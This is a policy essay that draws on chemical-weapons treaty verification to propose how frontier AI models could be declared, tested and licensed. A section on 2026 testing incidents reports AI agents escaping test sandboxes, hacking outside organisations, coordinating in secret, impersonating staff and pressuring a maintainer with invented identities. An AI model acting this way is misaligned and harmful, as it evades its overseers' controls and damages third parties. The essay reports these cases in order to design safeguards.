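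New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles California's law, with the same computing threshold (IRMI) and the same revenue threshold. Unlike California's law, it creates an office within the Department of Financial Services with authority to write rules (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state could therefore make its requirements more specific without a new statute. The office and the attorney general share enforcement (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

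Illinois has gone furthest. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Some disclosure duties begin in January 2027, but the audits do not start until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

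The Illinois auditor examines whether the developer complied with its obligations. An auditor could read the records of a biology test, interview the staff who ran it and confirm that the firm had kept its promise, without testing the model. This is like checking that a chemical plant's declaration is correct. It would catch a firm that lied about its tests, but if a test was too easy, the audit could only confirm that the firm had run it.

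### The European Union's power to evaluate

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator a legal right to test a model. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. These rules also cover open models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

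These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The office can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

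This power lets the Commission investigate models, but no model has to pass a Commission test before it goes on sale. A dangerous model could be in use for months before the AI Office had grounds to examine it.

The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 partly fills this gap. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign its safety chapter commit to testing their models internally and to having qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. Many developers could qualify for the second exception while few organisations are qualified to do the work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Developers that don't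 sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

### China's filing before launch

China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closest to a routine check before release. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms in registries kept by the Cyberspace Administration of China, as Carvao explains. The provider can do the assessment itself. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, so a company can develop and use a model internally without filing. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, the authorities can suspend its service.

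Carvao sees a parallel between China and Washington, since both governments want to see powerful models before the public does. The parallel is weaker in what the tests cover. China's system is closely tied to censorship and state supervision, and its 2023 rules do not specifically call for testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. The rules do show that a government can require a filing before many commercial launches, though this is much easier than measuring dangerous capabilities.

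### Drafts in Congress

Three federal proposals would change what US law requires of AI developers, but none has been enacted. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks much like California's, with liability of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also includes independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. In return, it would override state laws on AI development for three years. Supporters say it would make the state standards federal while still letting state attorneys general enforce them.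 Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block some releases. No text had appeared by 14 September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised Reuters' reporting from aides and others close to the talks. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has spoken of "independent judges".

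Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is not part of those talks. In October she published six principles, under which NIST would set standards and government and outside testers would test models continuously, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Of the three proposals, hers commits most clearly to compulsory outside testing, but it is the furthest from being a bill because it has no legislative text and leaves the penalties undecided.

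### The duties compared

| Instrument | Kind of duty | Outside test of the model | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Yes, if the developer agrees | No penalty in the order |
| CAISI and UK institute agreements | Voluntary | Yes, if the developer agrees | No legal penalty |
| California; New York from 2027 | Disclosure only | Not required | Fines for failing to disclose |
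| Illinois from 2027 | Disclosure, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Not required; auditors check compliance | Fines |
| EU AI Act | Mandatory testing by the developer | Mandatory if the Commission demands it | Fines; possible restriction or recall |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Expected of signatories, with exceptions | Must show compliance another way |
| China's 2023 rules | Mandatory assessment and filing | Not required; the provider may assess itself | Possible suspension of the service |

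## Deciding which models must be declared and tested

A chemical firm can check published lists to see whether it must file a declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and whether inspectors might visit. An equivalent rule for AI is harder to write because nobody has a list of dangerous models. Legislators have mostly relied on training compute, the number of computing operations a developer used to train a model.

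### Four classes of plant

The CWC generally sets two thresholds for each class of chemical. Countries must declare plants that exceed the lower threshold, and plants that exceed the higher one are also open to inspection. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site gives the figures in *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*.

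| Class | Contents | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents with little or no peaceful use | Production facilities declare every year | Any declared production facility |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with limited commercial use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
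| Other chemical production facilities | Carbon compounds outside the Schedules | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the compound contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The plants in the last row may never have handled a weapons chemical. They are open to inspection because their equipment could make one, as the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains.

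The OPCW (2025) carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 137 at other plants. The riskiest sites get the most scrutiny. Calculated from the OPCW's figures, visits to Schedule 1 facilities averaged about 21 inspector-days, compared with about 8 at the other plants.

Governments also report national totals that include amounts too small for a site declaration. In Britain, 253 organisations supplied figures for these totals in 2025, while nine filed Schedule 2 site declarations and none filed for Schedule 3, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

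Arms control as a whole matches scrutiny to danger less closely. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the intensity of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19. The researchers attribute such exceptions to the politics of each negotiation. The scores are rough, since they depend on weights the team chose and were produced in a two-day research sprint. The team thinks reporting duties and triggers will transfer to frontier AI more easily than deep access to systems.

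### Past and planned activity

Each CWC member with relevant industry declares by 31 March what its plants did in the previous calendar year. For scheduled chemicals, it also declares what the plants expect to do in the coming year. That forecast is due 90 days before the year begins for Schedule 1 and 60 days before for Schedules 2 and 3. If a Schedule 2 or 3 plant later plans activity beyond the forecast, the government must declare it at least five days before it starts.

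Many declarations arrive late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 101 members that had declared their 2024 activities by the end of March 2026, 25 of which had missed the deadline. Kuwait was almost a year late. A chemical plant will probably still be there when a late declaration arrives, but an AI developer could release a model before then. A testing law should therefore start the waiting period before release only when the regulator has a complete declaration.

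### Selection by risk and chance

The OPCW has far more plants than it can visit. In 2015 it had 4,278 inspectable sites in the "other" class and a budget for 169 inspections. Gulay and Forman (2015), in *Data Analytics and the CWC*, describe how a computer program makes the choice. It begins by giving each site a relevance score:

A15 = *N*^1.5 × *M* × *G* × *P* × *A*

*N* is the number of plants on the site that make the relevant compounds, *M* reflects their output, and *G* reflects the type of product. *P* depends on whether the site makes compounds with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and *A* depends on whether inspectors have visited before. Because of the exponent, a site with four plants scores eight times as much as a site with one, other things being equal.

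The program sorts each country's uninspected sites into thirds by score. In 2015 the OPCW set aside 20% of its inspections for sites it had already visited. Of the rest, 85% went to the top third, 10% to the middle and 5% to the bottom, so even a low-scoring site had some chance of a visit. The treaty also caps how many inspections a country can receive each year at Schedule 3 and other plants. The cap is three plus 5% of the sites the country has declared in those classes, up to 20.

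The method steers inspectors towards riskier sites, but only loosely. In the plan for 2022, high-scoring sites made up 22% of those open to inspection and 40% of those selected, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). Within the top third, the score had little effect. Low-scoring sites were 14% of that pool and 25% of the selections from it. This is probably because inspections must be spread across countries, and a small country's top third may contain plants that would rank low elsewhere.

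A lottery suits frontier AI less well, because a model has only one first release, while a plant that inspectors skip this year may be selected next year. If Belfield is right that only a few companies need watching, regulators could test every model above the higher threshold and use the lottery only for models below it.

### Why the lists need a rule behind them

The Schedules list only the toxic chemicals that states have chosen for verification. The treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill or harm through its action on life processes, in the text reproduced by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The ban on making such chemicals for hostile use, whether or not they are scheduled, is called the general purpose criterion.

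The general purpose criterion made it illegal to use Novichok nerve agents as weapons even while they were missing from the Schedules. Soviet chemists developed these agents during the Cold War, but the Schedules still did not list them in 2018, when someone used one to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a Russian former double agent living in England.

Getting them listed took much longer. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed the change on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). CBW Events (2019) reported that Russia objected to it the following April and that Burundi objected to a rival Russian proposal. Because of those objections, both proposals went to the full conference of member states, which approved them in November 2019. This was the first change to the lists since the treaty took effect in 1997,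 according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The additions came into force on 7 June 2020, nearly 20 months after the first proposal. AI capabilities change so quickly that a list revised at this pace could be out of date before it took effect.

### Four triggers for AI

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. For AI, that quantity could be training compute, measured capability or the developer's size. The threshold could also be secret.

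Training compute is a popular measure partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but there is little agreement on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four set a limit above which training would be prohibited, and those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

The threshold for a scheduled chemical is an amount set for that particular substance, since a kilogram of one compound may matter more than a tonne of another. A training compute threshold measures only an amount, so it is more like the rule for other chemical production facilities, where size is a rough guide to what a plant could do.

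Compute also becomes a worse guide to a model's ability over time, because developers need less of it to reach the same ability as algorithms improve. A fixed threshold therefore lets through more capable models each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Another way to stay under a threshold is to fine-tune an existing model, meaning train it further for a particular purpose, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Developers can also let a model reason for longer or make more attempts at each task. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that does more computation when used. None of the regimes it surveys imposes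 a duty based on computation during use.

Distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one, causes a similar problem. The small model keeps much of the larger one's performance, so the computation used to train it is a poor guide to what it can do. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends also counting the computation a model uses in operation. This would help, but that amount isn't fixed for a given model, since a user can often decide how long to let it run.

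Selecting models by measured capability gets closer to the actual concern, but a regulator would then need a test result to decide whether to require a test. A short screening test could solve this, but it would miss any ability that it didn't cover or was too brief to bring out, and any model that a developer built for its own staff and never submitted.

A developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up with a billion dollars of investment and no sales would escape California's heavier duties, as would a small firm that fine-tuned a powerful open model. The main argument for using the developer's size anyway is that large firms can afford to comply.

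A classified threshold, like the cyber-only one in the June 2026 order, makes it harder for developers to aim just below it. It also prevents them from determining which of their own models it covers, so officials have to do that.

These triggers would work better together. Training compute can determine which models a developer declares, because it is known early and fairly easy to check. A screening test can then determine which of those models need a full test. Neither would catch everything, so a law would also need a general rule with no numerical threshold.

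### When the test should take place

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing a model just before release is too late for some of the worst risks. Someone could steal the model as soon as it exists, employees could misuse it in secret, or it could pursue goals its developer never intended, possibly even during training. METR points out that laboratories working with dangerous pathogens need strong security long before they have a product. It wants developers to forecast their next models' capabilities and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. METR still thinks testing before release is likely to be necessary.

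The case against earlier testing is that it costs more and measures an unfinished model. Specialists have to be available more often, and each round of tests can delay development. Later training may add skills, so a low score halfway through offers limited reassurance. If the developer hasn't added its safeguards yet, the result also won't show what members of the public could get the finished product to do.

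This is a good argument against repeating the full test throughout development, but a much weaker one against a single short test before a model goes into wide internal use. A thief or an employee may get the model without its safeguards, so the unprotected version is the right one to test for those risks. Testing can't stop a theft, as METR acknowledges, but with an early result a developer would know how closely to guard the model.

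A sensible schedule would therefore have three stages. The developer would declare a large training run before starting it, much as chemical plants declare their plans for the coming year. It would screen the model before giving it to staff beyond the development team. The full test would come before release, on the version to be released, and the developer would repeat it after any major change. A model that did badly in the screening would need the full test even if the developer never planned to release it.

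### One developer, four models

Suppose a law set two thresholds, as the treaty does, but based them only on training compute. Developers would have to declare any model above 10^25 operations and fully test any model above 10^26. Models between the two thresholds would enter a weighted lottery. For models below 10^25, developers would report only how many they had trained. Suppose also that an invented company, Larkmoor, has four models.

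| Model | Training operations | Use | Result under the law | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 3 × 10^26 | General assistant, about to go on sale | Full test | Yes |
| Plover | 1.5 × 10^26 | Turns text into video; can't write code or answer questions | Full test | No, wrongly caught |
| Wren | 2 × 10^25 | Answers customers' questions about bills | Declaration and lottery | Yes |
| Swift | 4 × 10^24 | Finds and exploits software flaws; staff use only | Included in the count | No, wrongly missed |

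Larkmoor made Swift by distilling Heron and then fine-tuning it on security work. Swift attempts each task up to 500 times, and the law counts none of that computation. Swift is probably the most dangerous of the four in a cyberattack, but the regulator learns only that Larkmoor has one small model.

The law could add a parent model's compute to the total for any model derived from it. Swift's total would then be just over 3 × 10^26, enough to require a full test. But if Larkmoor had also distilled Wren from Heron, the rule would require a full test of Wren too, though it is a harmless billing assistant. The CWC's rules on mixtures address a similar problem. They generally exempt mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, unless the total weight and the ease of recovering the chemical make them a risk. The law could likewise exempt a derived model if a screening test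 showed that users couldn't easily recover its parent's dangerous abilities. With screening, Plover wouldn't need the full test either.

As a backstop, the law could require developers to declare any model they had reason to believe could seriously help with a weapon or a cyberattack, whatever its size. Larkmoor built Swift to break into software, so it could not credibly claim ignorance. This rule would go further than the general purpose criterion, which makes hostile use of an unlisted chemical illegal but doesn't require anyone to declare the chemical. A dishonest developer could still choose not to declare Swift, so a regulator would need other ways to find it.

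### What a declaration would contain

The treaty's form for Schedule 2 plants is a good starting point for an AI declaration. Here is how Larkmoor might fill one in for Swift:

| A Schedule 2 plant declares | An AI developer would declare | Larkmoor's entry for Swift |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical's name, structure and registry number | The model's name, version and digital fingerprint | Swift 1.2, fingerprint attached |
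| The plant's owner and address | The developer and the data centres that hold the model's files | Larkmoor; one leased data centre |
| Whether the plant is dedicated or multi-purpose | Whether the model is general or specialised, and which models it came from | Specialised; distilled from Heron |
| Production capacity | Training compute with and without parent models, and the most work allowed per task | 10^24 to 10^25 alone, 10^26 to 10^27 with Heron; 500 attempts |
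| Amounts made, used and traded last year | Who has used the model so far | 40 security staff since March |
| Amounts expected next year | Planned training, wider use and release | 300 engineers from June; no release planned |
| Purposes and types of recipient | Purposes and outside recipients | Testing Larkmoor's own software; none |
| No equivalent | Results of dangerous-capability tests | Completed 7 of 10 steps of a practice attack |

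The digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's files. The code changes if the files change, so an inspector can use it to check whether the model a developer released is the one it tested.

Larkmoor gives its compute in ranges because exact figures could help a competitor. The treaty also uses ranges for Schedule 3 chemicals, the lowest being 30 to 200 tonnes and the highest more than 100,000 tonnes. For Schedule 2 plants, other member states can ask the OPCW for the site's name and address, its main activities and the names of its chemicals, but the treaty does not entitle them to its production capacity or the amounts it makes. A regulator could similarly publish that Swift exists and what it is for, and keep the other entries confidential.

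If Larkmoor later decided to give Swift to a customer, it would have to update the declaration first. The treaty's five-day notice period would be too short for a full test, so an AI version would need to allow several weeks.

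## Testing for dangerous capabilities without spreading them

To find out whether a model like Larkmoor's Swift can break into a company's network, a tester has to let it try, usually with its safeguards off, so the test creates some of the danger it measures. Armies preparing for chemical attack have a similar problem, because they need real nerve agent to check that a mask or detector works.

### Small amounts of nerve agent

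The CWC allows such work within limits, set out in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. A member may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may have no more than one tonne at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. The annex also limits where it can make the chemicals.

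| Place of production | Purpose | Limit per year | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country's "single small-scale facility" | Any of the four | The national limit of one tonne | Yes |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each | No |

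The single small-scale facility also has to use small equipment. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, all the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines can't be set up to run continuously. A government that wanted to switch to mass production would have to rebuild the plant, and inspectors would have a chance to notice.

A country must describe a new facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before work starts there and agree on inspection procedures before it opens. Each year the country reports how much of each chemical the facility made and used, what the chemicals were used for, and the most it stored at any one time. Inspectors check these figures through visits and instruments that stay on site. A country may send the chemicals only to another member, which may not pass them on.

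The laboratory exemption doesn't cover protective work. A university could make 50 grams of an agent for medical research without declaring it to the OPCW, but a defence laboratory can't make any outside the two inspected sites. The stricter rule makes sense because defence research is the permitted work that most resembles a weapons programme.

### Building part of a weapon to study it

The BWC has no such figures. Its first article bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic (disease-preventing), protective or other peaceful purposes". A few vials of anthrax for testing a vaccine would be allowed, but a large tank would be hard to justify. The same article also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no explicit exception for protective work. Miller, Engelberg and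 Broad (2001) pointed out in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* that the treaty does not define defensive research either.

Their article disclosed three secret American projects. In the first, Clear Vision, the CIA tried and failed to buy a small Soviet germ bomb, then built a replica, without a fuse, to measure how well it spread its contents. In the second, a Pentagon agency assembled a germ factory in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament think tank, identifies this one as Project Bacchus. Both projects used simulants, harmless substances that behave like the real agents.

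The third plan, part of Project Jefferson, involved a real pathogen. Russian scientists had modified anthrax so that it overcame Russia's own vaccine in hamsters, and American officials had asked for a sample but had not received one. The Pentagon wanted to make its own version of the strain to find out whether its soldiers' vaccine still worked against it. It had not yet made the strain when the story appeared.

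The Bush administration said that all three projects were defensive and that the treaty allowed them. The CIA had reports that at least one country was trying to buy the Soviet bombs. But when government experts reviewed Clear Vision after the tests, a State Department official argued that the ban on weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former chief lawyer of the US arms control agency, called the administration's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation", according to *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001).

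The replica bomb is the hardest of the three to defend, because the clause on weapons doesn't mention protective purposes. The government's best argument is that a device with no fuse, built for measurement, isn't designed for hostile use. The anthrax plan was more dangerous but fits the treaty more easily, since a small amount of anthrax for testing a vaccine is close to what the first clause permits.

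Much of the damage came from keeping the projects secret. James Leonard, who led the American team that negotiated the treaty, called the research "foolish, but not illegal" and thought it should have been open to scientists and the public. A European official told Brugger that the projects would make it easier for other countries to pass off questionable work as biodefence. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes detectors and protective equipment as plainly defensive, and "threat assessment" projects as less convincingly so.

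Secrecy also weakened control inside the government. According to Miller and colleagues, the White House learned of Clear Vision only after it had begun, and the Pentagon never told the White House about the Nevada factory. Officials told them that protecting such projects was a significant reason for rejecting the BWC protocol that year. A Pentagon spokeswoman denied this.

### What an AI tester handles

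Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that block harmful exchanges. Testers often switch the classifiers off so that blocking doesn't hide what a model can do. Developers also sometimes test "helpful-only" versions, which haven't been trained to refuse either. Anyone who stole one would have a more useful tool than the public product.

Test questions can be hazardous too. A good set of virology questions and answers is also a short guide to the problems that stop beginners. When a model answers correctly, the transcript may contain a working cyberattack or a corrected laboratory procedure, so the testers have to protect it.

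Some studies measure how much a model helps people with no laboratory training. Researchers give one group the model and another only the internet, then compare how far each gets with practical tasks. Participants keep whatever they learn, but researchers can limit the risk by using harmless organisms and common techniques, much as the Nevada factory ran on simulants. The result is then weaker evidence about work with a real pathogen.

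Developers also build dangerous models on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a large model on 80 sets of tasks that it could pass by cheating. In later tests the model broke out of a simulated enclosure, attacked simulated companies and, to satisfy an automated grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved less, which supports its view that cheating during training makes models more reckless. The experiment is the closest AI equivalent of Clear Vision. Another AI model simulated the outcome of every action, so the attacks did not reach real systems, but the experiment still produced a model with a proven tendency to take harmful actions.

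### Breaches during tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. The agents were looking for ways to pass their test, and they left each other messages even though they were supposed to work separately.

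Many of the agents' tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. One OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't grasp their significance, and testing resumed. The alert that exposed the breach came on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but wasn't using it on these tests. The company estimates that the system would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in.

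The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left a connection open. In one case, Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems ran. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed the break-ins.

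Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but changed that assessment in September after finding a fourth breach and studying the first three more closely (Anthropic, 2026). The models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. In a simulated test with similar features, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic still believes a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four breaches.

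Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left the internet connection open so that its tests would show what a human attacker could do with the model. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The institute ended every run within an hour of its security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access with weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

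A second outside tester disclosed incidents on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that one faulty scenario affected several of its customers. Its engineers had made up a company name that turned out to match a real web address.

Security researchers quoted in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) thought that developers who remove safeguards could do more to seal their test environments. Several organisations then tightened their procedures, but in October, agents in another firm's tests probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026). The agents did not reach any private data.

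### What a testing licence would require

The closest equivalent to a licence so far is Anthropic's set of conditions for outside organisations testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment has no internet access, and testers confirm this before every evaluation. They first let the model try to escape the environment under close supervision, and they check that each task has a solution. The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, and a live monitor ends any run that goes beyond them.

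These conditions address most of what went wrong in the summer. But Anthropic wrote them for its own partners and can change them, and although it says it follows them internally, nobody outside enforces that. A public licence should cover a developer's own testers as well, since OpenAI's breach happened in-house. It could set different terms for each kind of material:

| Material | Who may hold it | During the test | Afterwards |
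|---|---|---|---|
| Model with safeguards off | The developer; outside testers use it on the developer's machines | Named staff, sealed environment, live monitor | Access ends on a fixed date |
| Model made dangerous on purpose | The developer or one approved laboratory | Independent review before training; simulated surroundings | Deletion in front of a witness |
| Sensitive questions and answers | Their writers and the testers who need them | Use only inside the test environment | Removal from the test environment |
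| Harmful outputs | The tester and the developer | Complete logs | Restricted storage, then deletion |
| Materials for studies of beginners | A laboratory with biosafety approval | Harmless organisms, trained supervisors | Safe disposal |

The CWC's laboratory exemption suggests where to set the lower limit for licensing. A university could study a public model without a licence as long as the safeguards stayed on. A tester who switched them off would need a licence even for a single run, just as a defence laboratory can't make even one gram of nerve agent outside the inspected sites.

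The treaty's caps on quantity don't work for AI models. They work for nerve agent because an army needs far more of it than a laboratory does, and because tests use it up. Testing doesn't use up a model's files, and a thief needs only one copy. A licence can limit how many places store the files and how many people can access them, but these limits only improve security and don't make the model less capable.

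Regulators could instead cap the number of test runs. If each run has the same independent chance *p* of causing a breach, the chance of at least one breach in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Irregular says that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations have incidents. At exactly that rate, 1,000 runs would carry a risk of about 10%, and 10,000 runs about 63%. At the rate in AISI's test, even 20 runs would carry a risk of about 82%. The real figures could be higher or lower because the runs in the OpenAI and AISI incidents weren't independent, as agents in both used what others had left behind. A cap low enough to make much difference would also stop testers from finding abilities that appear only occasionally.

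A cap on computation per task is more promising and resembles the treaty's limit on the size of reaction vessels. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning were the main cause of its breach. But a determined attacker might pay for just as much computation, so testers would sometimes need permission to exceed the cap.

For each run, the records should show the model version, the safeguards removed, the person responsible, every network connection and how the run ended. Anthropic's fourth breach dated from January, and the company found it in August because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted harmful outputs straight after each test, it would have lost the evidence. Testers should, however, delete dangerous versions of a model once the work is done. An inspector can weigh a chemical stock but cannot prove that nobody kept a copy of a file, which is a good reason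 not to give the files to outside testers at all.

A licence should also require testers to report any unauthorised contact with an outside system. AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws would not have required a report of the Hugging Face breach.

A regulator would have to give approval before the test is urgent. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, so giving the treaty's 180 days' notice for each model would be impossible. The regulator could approve the tester and its standard environment well in advance, then require a short check before each run, because someone may have registered a made-up company's web address since the last check.

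The OPCW inspects laboratories that make nerve agent for defence, including government-run ones, and AISI's experience shows why government AI testers need inspection too. An inspector could look for open connections, read a sample of the logs and hold an unannounced drill. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and a drill would show whether they do.

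## Giving inspectors access to the plant or the model

Inspectors can check a declaration only if the owner lets them see things it would normally keep private. OPCW inspectors and chemical companies follow a settled routine, with fixed notice periods and rules on what a company may keep hidden. AI developers and their outside testers have no common standard and mostly agree on access case by case.

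### A plant inspection from notice to departure

The OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice before its inspectors reach a British plant that uses a Schedule 2 chemical, according to the UK government's guide for companies. For Schedule 3 plants and other chemical plants, the minimum is 120 hours. For a Schedule 1 facility, it is 24 hours before the team arrives in the country. The national authority phones the company as soon as it receives the notice.

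Two to four inspectors usually come, or up to six if they plan to take samples. British officials meet them at the airport, check their UN passports and read the mandate, which states the purpose of the visit. They also open the team's sealed bags and check the equipment against an approved list. Two civil servants and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down escort the team throughout the visit. The escorts help the company protect its secrets and keep the inspectors within their mandate, but they must also make sure the inspectors get what the treaty allows them.

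At the plant, a company representative briefs the inspectors for at most three hours, though one hour is usually enough. The inspectors need the briefing because the declaration contains little information about how the plant works. They may then take a short tour. Afterwards, they propose a plan of the areas they want to visit and discuss it with the company and the escorts.

Inspectors typically ask to see much more than the production line, including control rooms, disused plants, waste treatment areas, warehouses and first-aid rooms. According to the guide, companies should expect interest in air filters, detectors and medicines, presumably because unusual precautions could point to chemicals more toxic than the declared ones.

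Inspectors may not operate the plant. Its staff run the equipment and normally take any samples while the inspectors watch. The treaty's *General Rules of Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, let inspectors interview any employee with a government representative present. The government can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the question goes to the government in writing, and the team can record any refusal in its report.

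Inspectors then compare production logs, invoices and stock records to check that the quantities add up. If a plant began the year with 5 tonnes of a chemical, made 60, used 40 and sold 18, it should have 7 tonnes left, minus any waste and losses. If only 4 tonnes are in the tank, the company has to explain the difference. Inspectors review records from the previous three years at Schedule 2 plants, and from only the previous year at Schedule 3 and other plants.

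An inspection can last up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and up to 24 hours at a Schedule 3 or other plant. Schedule 1 inspections have no time limit. The team then has 24 hours to write its preliminary report, and the company can correct errors and point out sensitive passages in the draft. Before the inspectors leave, officials check that they have wiped their computers and have the company's consent for any documents they take. A British company that doesn't give the team enough access can be prosecuted.

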